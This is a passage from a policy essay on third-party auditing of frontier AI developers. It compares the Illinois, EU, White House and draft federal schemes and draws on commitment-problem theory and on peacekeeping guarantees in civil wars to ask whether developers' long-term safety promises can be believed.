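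Uuk welcomes the access powers but finds the rules on experts weak. The draft asks the Commission to consider an expert's ties to developers over the previous 12 months, while the EU's medicines agency looks back three years and its food safety agency five. The criteria focus on formal links such as contracts and shared ownership, so they miss research grants and free computing power. The Commission would have no duty to publish its findings, so outsiders might know that it had examined a model but not whether the model had passed.

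The greater limitation for long-term promises is that the Commission decides when to examine a company. An annual audit happens whether or not anyone suspects a problem. A regulator that oversees many companies will probably save its most intrusive power for cases where something already seems wrong, and an unnoticed lapse in security may give it no reason to use that power.

### The White House accord

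On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

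The companies committed to four layers of control. First, internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal and external reviewers.

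This design is reasonable, and in one respect it goes further than most of what the companies had already arranged. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the central test, whether the controls "are operating as intended". An assessor who applied that test seriously would have to inspect the company's monitoring and security as well as its models. Reporting directly to the board could also help, because executives would find it harder to hide a bad report.

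The accord leaves almost everything else to the companies. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard points out. It doesn't define independence or set a timetable. External reviewers report to the board committee, and the published terms don't require anyone to share the findings with the public or the government. The committee is supposed to make sure problems get fixed, but a company that ignored its auditor would face no penalty.

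Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, said it was a significant step for the leaders of every major American laboratory to commit to several layers of audits. Zuckerberg has a point, because critics can quote a public promise by six companies, but nobody has the authority to decide whether a company's outside assessments satisfy the accord.

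The signatories accepted that turning these steps into law might eventually make sense. Illinois would let a developer meet its requirements by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated, provided that the federal measure requires equivalent audits and incident reports. The accord requires neither, so it is very unlikely to qualify in its current form.

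### Licensed private verifiers

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a stronger federal scheme, the Great American AI Act. It would create independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses to check AI systems against public safety standards. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the plan favourably, which is unsurprising because Fathom has spent two years developing and promoting this model.

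Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would license verifiers to monitor frontier models continuously for catastrophic risk. The verifiers would run their own tests, using their own methods. If a verifier found that a system no longer complied or posed an imminent threat, it would notify the US attorney general and those of participating states, who could ask a court for penalties or an order against the developer.

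Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading companies, want different rules for outside audits. Fathom reports that Anthropic proposed licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for a lenient evaluator, and would let the government block a model that an outside assessment found unacceptably risky. OpenAI would let developers hire their own auditors, as they do now, and would give the government only an advisory role.

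Some states are also exploring outside audits. Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May 2026, and Virginia ordered a study. A California State Assembly committee analysed SB 813, a bill that would have a state agency designate verifiers with demonstrated expertise. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that California's effort was a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

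The main argument for private verifiers is that governments struggle to keep up with the technology, and specialised organisations could probably hire experts and update their tests faster than a public agency. Licensing could also reduce some of the conflicts of interest that arise when developers choose their own auditors, because a verifier that passed unsafe models could lose its licence.

The weak point of licensing private verifiers is competition. If developers can choose among them, each verifier has a reason to be slightly easier to work with than the others, and the licensing body may not notice until something goes wrong. Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than mandatory ones, and thinks participation should be compulsory where a failure could be catastrophic. With a single verifier, developers couldn't shop around, but everyone would depend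 on one organisation's competence. Even with private verifiers, the government would still need enough expertise to judge who deserves a licence.

The federal draft and the Illinois law would catch different failures. Fathom stresses that verifiers under the federal draft would test whether a system is dangerous rather than merely confirm that a company does what it claims. These verifiers could miss a broken promise, while an Illinois auditor could miss a danger that the company's commitments don't cover.

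### If the developer dismisses its auditor

The table shows how each instrument would apply if a developer got rid of its auditor after a bad finding.

| Instrument | Would the developer need a replacement? | Would outsiders hear of the dismissal? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, to complete that year's audit | Not necessarily |
| RAISE Act and SB 53 | Only if its own framework promises outside assessment | Perhaps indirectly, from its next report on a new model |
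| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the model needs external evaluation and no exception applies | The evaluator could publish, if it worked under the Code's protections for testing after release |
| Commission evaluation | The developer cannot dismiss the Commission's experts | Does not arise |
| White House accord | Yes, but nobody enforces this | The board committee probably would; the public might not |
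| Federal discussion draft | Fathom describe no rule | Attorneys general might, if the verifier had already notified them |

In Illinois, the effect of dismissing an auditor would depend on whether the auditor had already delivered the final report. Suppose a developer hires an auditor in March 2028, and in September the auditor shares a draft which finds that the company released a model without a test its framework required. If the auditor delivers the final report on October 1, the company must publish a redacted version by October 31, even if it then dismisses the auditor. But if the company cancels the contract in September, it has received no final report and has nothing to publish.

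The company would then have to hire another auditor, who might well find the same missing test. But the Illinois General Assembly did not require developers to announce or explain a change of auditor. The second auditor could ask for the first one's draft as material reasonably necessary to the audit, but only if it knew the draft existed. Confidentiality terms might stop the first auditor from telling anyone about the draft, including the attorney general.

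Employees offer some protection, because the Act forbids retaliation against staff responsible for safety risks who tell the attorney general about a suspected violation. One of them could report the missing test. The dismissal itself would not break any rule, but if the company never found a replacement, it would be liable for failing to have the audit done, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

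A developer could also publish a critical report in 2028 and then choose a gentler auditor for 2029, and the law would treat the change as routine. Gounardes's bill has no explicit rule against this either, but it would let New York's regulators set further conditions to protect auditors' independence. They could use that power to require developers to explain any change of auditor.

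## Why promises made for years ahead are hard to believe

A developer may mean everything it promises when it hires an auditor in March and still dismiss the auditor in September if a rival has released a better model or a promised test is holding up a launch. Outsiders who can foresee this in March have a reason to doubt the promise, even if they trust the people making it.

Much of the theory about such promises comes from the study of war and arms control, where no court can force the parties to keep their word. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that enforcing a promise requires at least an authority that can punish and a way to tell when punishment is due. The disarmament talks after the Second World War had trouble with both. Often the only punishment available was for the other side to denounce the agreement, and even certain punishment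 would not have deterred violations that nobody could detect. Some promises were also too vague to enforce, because no inspector could have said what would count as breaking them.

The penalty for breaking a promise also has to be big enough. In one of Schelling's games, a player tries to commit to a move by accepting a penalty for choosing anything else. The commitment works only if the penalty is greater than 2, the amount the player would gain by backing out. If the penalty is smaller, the other player knows that the first player will back out, and the first player simply loses the amount of the penalty.

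An AI auditor mainly helps detect broken promises and leaves punishment to others. It can also make a vague promise easier to enforce by insisting on terms it can check.

### Honest intentions and changing incentives

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war is costly for both sides and there should be some settlement that both would prefer. Fearon gave two main reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach one. The first is an information problem, in which each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a reason to bluff. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to war, but at least one would later have an incentive to break it.

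Fearon illustrated the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk death in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without an effective sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone, even though each understands the other perfectly. Repeated meetings don't help, because whoever is killed can't retaliate at the next one.

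In Fearon's model of preventive war, a declining state attacks a rising one because it fears the peace it would otherwise have to accept later. The rising state will be able to demand more once it is stronger, and it cannot bind itself not to. This happens even though the model has no hidden information and neither state's motives change.

Most proposals for auditing AI developers, including that of Brundage and colleagues, address the information problem. A good audit could establish whether a company protects its model weights today. But even if an auditor could be certain that every executive sincerely intended to keep those protections for five years, outsiders would still not know what the executives or their successors would do in year four if the protections were making the company lose its lead.

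A developer can change its practices after an audit. Computer programs that bargain with each other face much the same problem. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that such programs can make credible commitments by letting each other inspect their source code before they deal. Those commitments are less credible if someone can change the code after the inspection.

Better information can make agreement less likely. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became increasingly confident that he wanted more than it was willing to concede. Civil wars are also hard to explain by ignorance alone. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the two sides usually understood each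 other's strength and resolve well.

### When power shifts too far and too fast

Powell worked out when a commitment problem makes agreement break down. In the model, two parties share a benefit worth 1 in every period. They value the next period at a fraction δ of the present one, so the whole stream is worth B = 1/(1 − δ). Either party can fight to secure a share, but fighting destroys some of the benefit. Party 1 could secure M₁(t) by fighting at time t, and party 2 could secure M₂(t).

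Suppose party 1 is weak now but will soon be stronger. To keep party 2 from fighting, it can offer all of today's benefit plus a share of the future. But it can't credibly promise to accept less in the next period than it could then get by fighting, which is M₁(t+1). The most it can offer is therefore 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]. If party 2 could get more than that by fighting now, it will fight. Rearranging this gives Powell's condition for breakdown:

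δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how far power shifts toward party 1 in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the amount left over after each party receives what it could get by fighting. Agreement breaks down when the shift exceeds the surplus.

In a simple case, war destroys a fraction d of what the parties are dividing, and party 1's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. If both parties are patient enough, agreement fails when Δ(1 − d) > d. Suppose d = 0.2. If party 1's chance of winning rises from 40% to 60%, the left side is 0.16 and a deal is still possible. If it rises to 70%, the left side is 0.24 and the deal fails. If the same 30-point rise came in two equal steps, the left side would be only 0.12 at each step, below the 0.2 threshold, so the speed of the shift matters as well as its size.

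A government deciding whether to regulate an AI developer may face a similar choice. It could pass a blunt law now, securing some safety but losing some of the technology's benefits, or it could accept the developer's promise to restrain itself. If the company will be only slightly harder to regulate next year, the promise may be good enough. If its next model could make it far richer and more important to national security, the government has a reason to act now. The analogy is loose, since legislatures are not single actors and can amend their laws. But it suggests that a promise to hold back a model when AI progress accelerates dramatically is especially hard to believe, because the company would have to keep it just when its position is changing fastest. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to states and considers commitment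 problems the greater danger.

Companies, like states, are made up of people with different interests. In another of Powell's models, a faction in charge of a state may choose war because victory would improve its chances of staying in power, even though the state as a whole would do better to settle. Similarly, a chief executive who expects to lose the job if a launch is delayed has a reason to break a promise that the company would be better off keeping.

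Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue that existing accounts of the commitment problem, including Powell's, fail the historian Geoffrey Blainey's test that a theory of why wars start should also explain why they end. This criticism matters less for judging a promise in advance, but Powell's condition offers little guidance on how a company that has broken its word could regain trust.

Fearon suggests that a rising state may want to prevent this problem by giving away some of its future strength, which makes it safer for other states to leave it alone. A developer could likewise give an outsider powers that the developer cannot easily take back. Peace settlements sometimes use foreign guarantors for a similar purpose.

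### What an auditor adds

A small example shows how much an auditor could help. The numbers are invented for illustration, and the units could be millions of dollars.

Keeping a promise costs the developer c, perhaps in sales lost while it finishes a test. If it breaks the promise, outsiders detect the breach with probability p, and the developer then loses L in fines, lost customers and so on. A developer that cares only about these costs keeps the promise if c ≤ pL. With p = 0.2 and L = 50, it keeps the promise if doing so costs at most 10.

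Suppose the promise costs the developer 6 in the first year but 25 in the third, because rivals have caught up. The developer will keep it in the first year and break it in the third, and anyone who foresees the rising cost can predict the breach. If an auditor raises p to 0.8, the limit rises to 40, and the developer will keep the promise in the third year too.

A detection rate of 0.8 may be optimistic. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud usually stays hidden. Andersen's former clients came under extra scrutiny, which made any existing fraud more likely to be found. The results suggest that in normal times only about a third of corporate frauds are detected, even though large public companies already have auditors. At that rate, the limit in the example would be about 17.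 A missed safety test might be easier to find than a deliberate fraud, but a developer could also try to hide it.

The larger problem is that the developer may be able to dismiss the auditor before breaking its promise. Suppose it loses D by doing so. Its expected loss is 40 if it breaks the promise with the auditor in place, and D + 10 if it dismisses the auditor first. It will choose the option with the smaller loss, so the limit is the smaller of 40 and D + 10.

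| Cost of dismissal (D) | Highest cost at which the developer keeps its promise | Amount the auditor adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 30 or more | 40 | 30 |

The auditor can add no more to deterrence than the developer would lose by dismissing it. When that loss, D, is 5, the developer still breaks its promise in the third year, after two years of accurate and favourable audits. More staff or deeper access would not help, because raising the chance of detection to 0.8 would deter the developer no more than raising it to 0.3.

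A developer that invited an auditor voluntarily can drop it without finding a replacement, which might save its staff some time. Switching auditors is a bigger problem for a company that must have one. CUHK Business School reports that companies often keep an auditor whose reputation has suffered, because a new one needs time to learn the business and the change carries risks.

For such a developer, D is mainly embarrassment, which depends on whether outsiders notice the departure and how they judge it. D may be close to zero if a company lets a pilot expire, but higher if it ends an arrangement it has urged competitors to adopt. Anthropic, for example, has urged its competitors to adopt embedded evaluators.

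A duty to hire a replacement would help even if a developer still lost little by dismissing its auditor. If the new auditor raised the chance of detection to 0.5, a developer that dismissed the old one and then broke its promise would expect to lose 5 + 25, so the limit would be 30 instead of 15. The yearly audit in Illinois should have some of this effect, although the small fine for skipping one would add little to D.

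### Why an auditor might stay silent

So far, the auditor in the example has reported every breach it discovered. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) discusses work by the economist Linda DeAngelo, who defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a breach and report it. The auditor in the example could raise the overall chance of detection to 0.8 by discovering three-quarters of the breaches that outsiders would miss. If it reported only half of what it discovered, that chance would be 0.5, and the limit would fall from 40 to 25 even if the developer could never dismiss the auditor.

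An auditor that cares only about its own losses will report a breach only if it expects to lose more by staying silent than by losing future access. Suppose reporting would lose it access worth 12, while exposure of its silence would lose it reputation worth 40. If the chance of exposure is 25%, the expected loss from silence is 10, so the auditor stays silent. At 50%, the expected loss is 20, so it reports. A developer that knows its auditor will stay silent can ignore it, and the limit returns to 10 however damaging dismissal would be.

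Short of a cover-up, an auditor might still soften a sentence or put off a criticism until the next report. METR's investigators at OpenAI admitted to feeling some pressure of this kind.

DeAngelo explained how an auditor can become dependent on a client. Auditors bid low to win a new client because they expect later audits to cost less to perform once they know the business. They recover the money through higher profits in later years, which they lose if the client leaves, so the client can put pressure on them. But an auditor caught going easy on one client may lose others too, so an auditor with more clients has more to lose. DeAngelo therefore concluded that large audit firms should be more independent. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that audits get much cheaper with experience, and found parts of the argument vague.

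AI evaluators fit this theory badly. METR, for example, mainly stands to lose access rather than fees. The few frontier developers also may not punish an evaluator for being lenient. If they prefer gentle reports, evaluators who hope to work for them have more reason to stay silent. The bond has to come from donors, governments and readers who care whether the evaluator is honest.

Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, found evidence that auditors can resist this pressure. They examined 499 local offices of America's five largest accounting firms, where losing one big client could hurt badly. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, auditors were more likely to warn that a company might fail if it was a large client of the office, even though such warnings make clients more likely to change auditors. Reynolds and Francis think the auditors were protecting their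 reputations and guarding against lawsuits.

That seriously challenges the idea that dependent auditors stay silent, but it may not carry over to AI. An accounting firm that missed a problem at a giant company could face damages larger than its annual revenue, while a nonprofit evaluator's main risk may be embarrassment. The study also assumed that auditors treated small clients objectively, so it could not show whether they were too lenient with everyone. Studies that compare auditors' reports with independent measurements test this more directly.

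Schelling quotes an extreme example of guarantors who were willing to harm themselves to stay credible. According to an old history of India, the Bhats and Charans, revered as bards in the west of the country, guaranteed agreements between chiefs. If a chief broke his word, the guarantor threatened to wound himself and, if that failed, to kill himself. Chiefs usually gave in because they feared the disgrace and because the guarantors were known to carry out their threats. An auditor can build a much milder version of that reputation by publishing a finding even when it loses a valuable relationship as a result.

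### Reputation, false alarms and renegotiation

The example treats each promise as a single transaction. Schelling observed that people often keep their word because the trust they would lose is worth more than the gain from cheating once. Suppose a developer caught breaking its promise would also lose future cooperation worth 30. Without an auditor, it would give up as much as 16 to keep the promise, and with a permanent auditor as much as 64. But if it could still dismiss the auditor at a loss of 5, the limit would be only 21.

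Reputation helps more if outsiders treat the dismissal itself as a sign of bad faith. If the developer lost the same cooperation, worth 30, as soon as it dismissed the auditor, the limit would rise to 45. Schelling also suggested that parties to a one-time deal can build trust by dividing it into small steps. A developer could similarly release a model in stages and let the auditor check each one.

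*Conditional Recall* notes, though, that reputation works only when monitoring is accurate and players are patient. A company that expects its next model to give it a decisive lead may care much less about future cooperation, just when keeping its promise would require the greatest sacrifice.

False alarms make an auditor less useful and can make even an honest developer want to dismiss it. In the original example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the auditor wrongly reports a breach, costing an innocent developer 50. Keeping the auditor then costs an honest developer 5 on average, the same as dismissing it. Keeping the promise costs c + 5 either way, while dismissing the auditor and breaking the promise costs 15. The limit is therefore 10, the same as with no auditor. Letting a company respond to a draft report should reduce false alarms, but it also lets the company try to argue away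 accurate findings.

Renegotiation could matter even more. If a developer would lose 8 from bad publicity by rewriting its promise, it will rewrite it whenever keeping it would cost more than that, and a compliance review will find no breach. Punishments can also change. If regulators usually settle for a penalty of 20 instead of 50, the limit with a permanent auditor falls from 40 to 16. But a developer might refuse to make a promise it could never revise, and some revisions remove tests that have become pointless.

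The developer can also renegotiate the audit. Powell describes another of Fearon's models, in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. If each small gain shifts power only slightly, the states never fight. One makes a series of demands, each just small enough for the other to accept. A developer could similarly ask its auditor to accept an escort, then a list of approved interviewees, then a longer wait before publication. Each request might be reasonable, and the auditor might not think any of them worth losing access over. But if it agreed to all of them, it would have less evidence to publish and less leverage to refuse the next request, and the developer would never have to dismiss it.

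## Third-party guarantees in peace settlements

Civil wars involve an extreme form of the commitment problem, because rebels who hand over their weapons may be killed if the government breaks its promise, while a company that breaks a safety promise risks a fine or bad publicity. These wars have also left a long record of what happened when outsiders guaranteed a settlement and what happened after they left.

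### Disarming without trust

Between 1940 and 1990, negotiations ended 55% of wars between states but only 20% of civil wars. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), the political scientist Barbara Walter attributed this gap to what happens after a settlement. States that make peace keep their armies, so they can still defend themselves against a surprise attack. The two sides in a civil war have to merge into one country with one army. Each must eventually send its soldiers home and give up the territory it holds, after which it can neither punish a broken promise nor survive an attack.

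Because both sides can foresee this, each may think it safer to go on fighting, even if they have settled their quarrel and sincerely want peace.

Disarming in small, matching steps does not solve the problem, because one step will eventually leave a side defenceless, and its opponent can wait until then to attack. A plan that is 95% safe may not reassure the people who would die if it failed. New courts and police forces offer little comfort at first, because former fighters from both sides run them.

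Walter argued that an outsider can make the promises believable by undertaking to protect both sides until the new government and army are in place. But the outsider's own promise must be credible too, and Walter set three conditions for that:

- The guarantor has its own reasons to keep its word, such as an alliance, investments or old colonial ties.
- It is willing to use force, and has enough of it to punish whichever side cheats.
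- It shows its resolve in advance, for example by stationing soldiers where any attack would hit them.

### What happened in 41 civil wars

Walter tested the argument on the 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. The two sides held serious negotiations in 17 of them. Walter counted a settlement as successful if both sides had bargained over it, the opposition survived as a political force, and the war stopped for at least five years. Walter called a guarantee weak if an outside leader only publicly promised to intervene, moderate if the outsider sent at least 500 soldiers, and strong if it sent at least 10,000.

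| | Wars | Successful settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations with an outside guarantee | 6 | 6 |
| Negotiations without one | 11 | 2 |
| No serious negotiations | 24 | 0 |

The two settlements that succeeded without a guarantee, in Colombia and Yemen, fit the theory quite well. Neither country had large partisan armies to disband, so neither side had to become temporarily defenseless.

Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Long and bloody wars were more likely to end in a settlement, but only because the two sides were more likely to negotiate. Once talks had begun, the length of the war made no difference. A military stalemate helped, but less than a guarantee. Mediators had little effect, and ethnic wars were no harder to settle than others.

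Civil war negotiations often failed even after the two sides had reached an agreement. Walter's *Designing Transitions from Civil War* (1999) lists nine failed negotiations, five of which had produced a settlement that the two sides never carried out. Walter's *Committing to Peace* (2002), which extends the data to 1992, reports that 62% of negotiations produced a signed bargain, but the signatories failed to implement almost half of these.

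Six guaranteed settlements is a small sample, and their perfect success rate depends on debatable choices. Walter counted Ethiopian Emperor Haile Selassie's personal promise that Sudan's rebels would be safe as a guarantee. A 1979 accord in Chad promised a neutral force from three African countries, which did not arrive on time, and Walter did not count this as a guarantee. Walter also counted Lebanon's 1976 settlement as a success, although historians usually date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990. If Chad had a guarantee and Lebanon's settlement failed, then five of seven guaranteed settlements succeeded, compared with two of the other ten. The difference is still large, but it no longer supports the claim that guarantees always work.

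The terms of the settlement also affected how strong a guarantee had to be. Sudan's 1972 agreement gave the south its own regional government and half the posts in the army's southern command, and Haile Selassie's promise was enough to guarantee it. Lebanon's 1958 agreement did little more than create a four-member cabinet, and it needed 14,000 American troops. But good terms were not enough on their own. Nigeria's government offered the Ibo rebels an amnesty, public jobs and mostly Ibo police in their own areas, but no outsider guaranteed the offer and the talks failed.

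### Zimbabwe, 1979–80

In late 1979 the government of Zimbabwe Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) negotiated at Lancaster House in London with the Patriotic Front, an alliance of black rebel movements. The country had had a black prime minister, Abel Muzorewa, since June, but whites still controlled the army and the police. The rebels had a good chance of winning a free election in a country where 97% of the people were black. But first their fighters would have to gather at known assembly points, where the Rhodesian army could attack them. Two years earlier Robert Mugabe, one of the rebel leaders, had said he would rather control the army and let Ian Smith, the white prime minister at the time, have every seat in parliament than the other way round.

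The Patriotic Front signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth soldiers to Rhodesia and keep them there until a new government took office. Some would stay at the rebels' assembly points. The soldiers could not have defeated the Rhodesian army, but an attack on the rebels would probably have killed some of the soldiers and drawn Britain into the fighting. Mugabe later called their presence "really vital".

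Both sides also had ways to protect themselves. Many assembly points were near the borders with Mozambique and Zambia, so the rebels could escape if the army attacked. White Rhodesians got a fifth of the seats in the lower house, kept control of the air force and could hold British citizenship. They thought Britain was on their side, and Walter believes this made them more willing to take the risk. A guarantor apparently does not have to be neutral, and some bias can help if it reassures the side about to lose power.

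Mugabe won the election in early 1980 and the war did not resume. But from 1983 his army killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, where a rival rebel movement had its main support. Britain had guaranteed a safe transition, and its soldiers had left long before the killings began.

### Rwanda, 1993–94

In August 1993 Rwanda's government and the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel group, signed the Arusha Accords. In a review of a book about the negotiations, Walter wrote that by almost all indicators the war should have ended there. The mediators were skilled, the agreement gave both sides seats in the legislature and a fixed share of the army, and the United Nations offered to guarantee their security. Eight months later, Hutu extremists began a genocide that killed hundreds of thousands of people, most of them Tutsi.

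The UN was a poor guarantor by Walter's standards. Most of its members had little at stake in Rwanda, and a conference summary from the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum describes tight budgets, disagreements over the mission's mandate, and political damage from the killing of American and Pakistani peacekeepers in Somalia in 1993. Extremists in Rwanda had just seen that killing peacekeepers could drive a mission out. *The Arusha Negotiations, 1990–1994* (Dayal 2021) considers how the failure in Somalia may also have shaped the conflict in Rwanda in the months before the genocide.

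In January 1994 the mission's commander, Roméo Dallaire, passed on an informant's warning about hidden weapons and plans for mass killing. UN headquarters refused to let him seize the weapons. After extremists murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers in April, Belgium withdrew its troops, and the Security Council cut the mission to a few hundred people while the killing continued. The UN had acted as a monitor that could report a danger, but the settlement needed a guarantor that could stop it.

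The agreement may also have failed because some of Rwanda's leaders never wanted it. Human Rights Watch recounts that President Juvénal Habyarimana disavowed the earlier Arusha agreements in November 1992, in what became known as his "scrap of paper" declaration. Stettenheim, who studied the mediation, emphasises the danger of negotiations between a bitterly divided government and an unusually united rebel movement. Walter accepts that a guarantee cannot end a war the fighters want to continue. A stronger force might still have deterred the extremists or saved many lives, but it could not have made them sincere about the agreement.

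Rwanda is also a difficult case for Walter's method. The UN mission had about 2,500 soldiers just before the genocide, so by troop numbers alone it would probably have counted as a moderate guarantee. It looks like a bad guarantee mainly because of its weak mandate and its members' lack of commitment, which are harder to measure in advance. If researchers judge a guarantor's resolve only after a settlement has failed, they can attribute any failure to a lack of resolve.

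### Do monitors help without using force?

Walter concluded in 1997 that unarmed observers with no military backing would do little good. *Committing to Peace* is less strict and refers to outsiders who "enforce or verify" the transition. The difference matters for AI auditors because they can verify commitments but seldom enforce them.

Later research on peacekeeping gives some support to the looser version. Page Fortna, another political scientist, studied civil conflicts since the Second World War, focusing on the years after the Cold War. In 2011 Fortna told Legatis, in *Q&A*, that peacekeeping halves the risk of a return to war. Peacekeepers can make war less attractive and peace more rewarding. They can also calm each side's fears about the other's intentions, stop small incidents from escalating and discourage either side from shutting the other out of politics. Much of this work depends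 more on good information and communication than on firepower.

The same seems to hold between states. Fortna's *Interstate Peacekeeping* (2004) found that peace was more likely to last when peacekeepers were present. Peace also lasted longer under stronger ceasefire agreements, even after allowing for the war's death toll, the balance of power and how decisively one side had won. The terms linked to longer peace included demilitarised zones, explicit third-party guarantees and joint commissions to settle disputes.

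In 2009, Michaela Mattes and Burcu Savun distinguished between terms in civil war settlements that reduce fear, such as power-sharing, and terms that make a return to war more costly, such as an outside guarantee. Both kinds of terms helped peace last. In *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2020), Walter, Howard and Fortna argued that, given the evidence, researchers should stop asking whether peacekeeping works and study how, when and why it does.

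One objection is that outsiders may choose to guarantee settlements in wars that were about to end anyway. Walter answered it partly by comparing only the 17 wars with negotiations, and partly by looking at what happened when an expected guarantee was not provided. In Uganda in 1985, the two sides had agreed to share power and form a joint army. Britain and Canada then declined to join a peacekeeping force, and nobody carried out the agreement. This suggests that guarantees matter, but the two countries may have declined because they could see that the agreement was failing.

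Fortna's answer is more convincing because she first studied where peacekeepers go and then accounted for those differences when comparing outcomes. Peacekeepers tended to go to the harder cases, so a simple comparison would make them look less effective than they are.

### When the guarantor leaves

Outsiders can also stop a war without removing the reasons for it. Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen found in 2005 that ceasefires between states were more likely to collapse if outsiders had pressed the two sides to stop fighting. Kyle Beardsley found in 2008 that mediation made international crises easier to end but less likely to stay settled, especially when the mediator had used threats or rewards. When the pressure eases, one side may find it could get more by fighting again. *Peacekeeping: A Barrier to Durable Peace?* similarly calls it wishful thinking to believe that peacekeepers help the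 two sides reach a lasting settlement.

These findings concern outside pressure and mediation more than guarantees, but guarantors face a similar problem. In Laos and Vietnam, foreign forces withdrew after the settlements and fighting soon resumed. Walter thinks their presence did not help the negotiations, because everyone knew the forces would leave and often knew the date.

Sudan's settlement lasted longer, and at 11 years it easily passed Walter's five-year test. It survived the loss of its guarantor, Haile Selassie, whom Ethiopia's army overthrew in 1974, two years after he had given his promise. But in 1983 Sudan's president abolished the self-government that Haile Selassie had guaranteed to the south, and the civil war began again.

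Walter replies that outsiders only need to get the two sides through the dangerous period of disarmament, after which power-sharing has to keep the peace. This division of labour is reasonable when the danger eventually passes, but a temporary guarantor is less useful if the temptation to break the promise keeps returning or grows.

### Inspections that reveal too much

A guarantor cannot punish a breach that nobody has detected, and detection may require more access than the inspected side can safely give. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses this problem to explain why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though limits would save both sides money.

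Fear that the other side will cheat is the usual explanation, and a state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors would learn other things too. Someone who searches a military base for banned missiles may find out how best to attack it.

In their model, a state can pay k to try to build new weapons in secret, and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state detects the attempt with probability τ. The first state will keep a promise not to arm if:

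δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the value of the deal's benefits, which the state would lose if the other side caught it cheating. G is how much better off it would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and δ is the weight it gives to the next period. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

With the invented values δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1, S = 1 and G = 4, the state will keep its promise only if the detection rate, τ, is at least 0.61. If satellites and spies would detect only 30% of attempts to cheat, the deal needs inspectors. If any inspection good enough to detect more than half of attempts would also reveal enough secrets to make an attack worthwhile, no level of inspection would satisfy both sides. If the safe limit were 75%, they could agree on any detection rate from 61% to 75%.

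Iraq shows how badly this can end. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had concealed the programmes. The same office protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's resistance as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

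The United States and the Soviet Union did better with their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. The two sides settled on narrower checks. At one missile factory, the Americans devised a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

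A trusted third party could in principle inspect everything and report only whether the state had complied. But both sides would have to believe that it would report violations honestly and keep everything else secret. After the teams inspecting it were infiltrated, Iraq had good reason to doubt that a third party would keep its secrets.

AI developers similarly worry that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. How much an auditor must see depends on the question. A reviewer checking who can copy a model's weights needs access logs and approval records, but not the model's design. An assessor judging how much AI is speeding up a company's research, as METR did at Anthropic, needs many of the figures that competitors would most like to have. Reviews of compliance with specific promises may therefore be easier to arrange and publish than the broad risk assessments that evaluators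 have mostly done so far, although compliance reviews carry their own security risks.

### From peacekeepers to AI auditors

The table compares the two peace missions with METR's current arrangement at Anthropic.

| | Britain in Zimbabwe | The UN in Rwanda | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the outsider? | Both sides accepted it | Both sides accepted it | Anthropic |
| Who paid? | Outside governments | UN member states | METR's donors, though METR uses free AI tokens |
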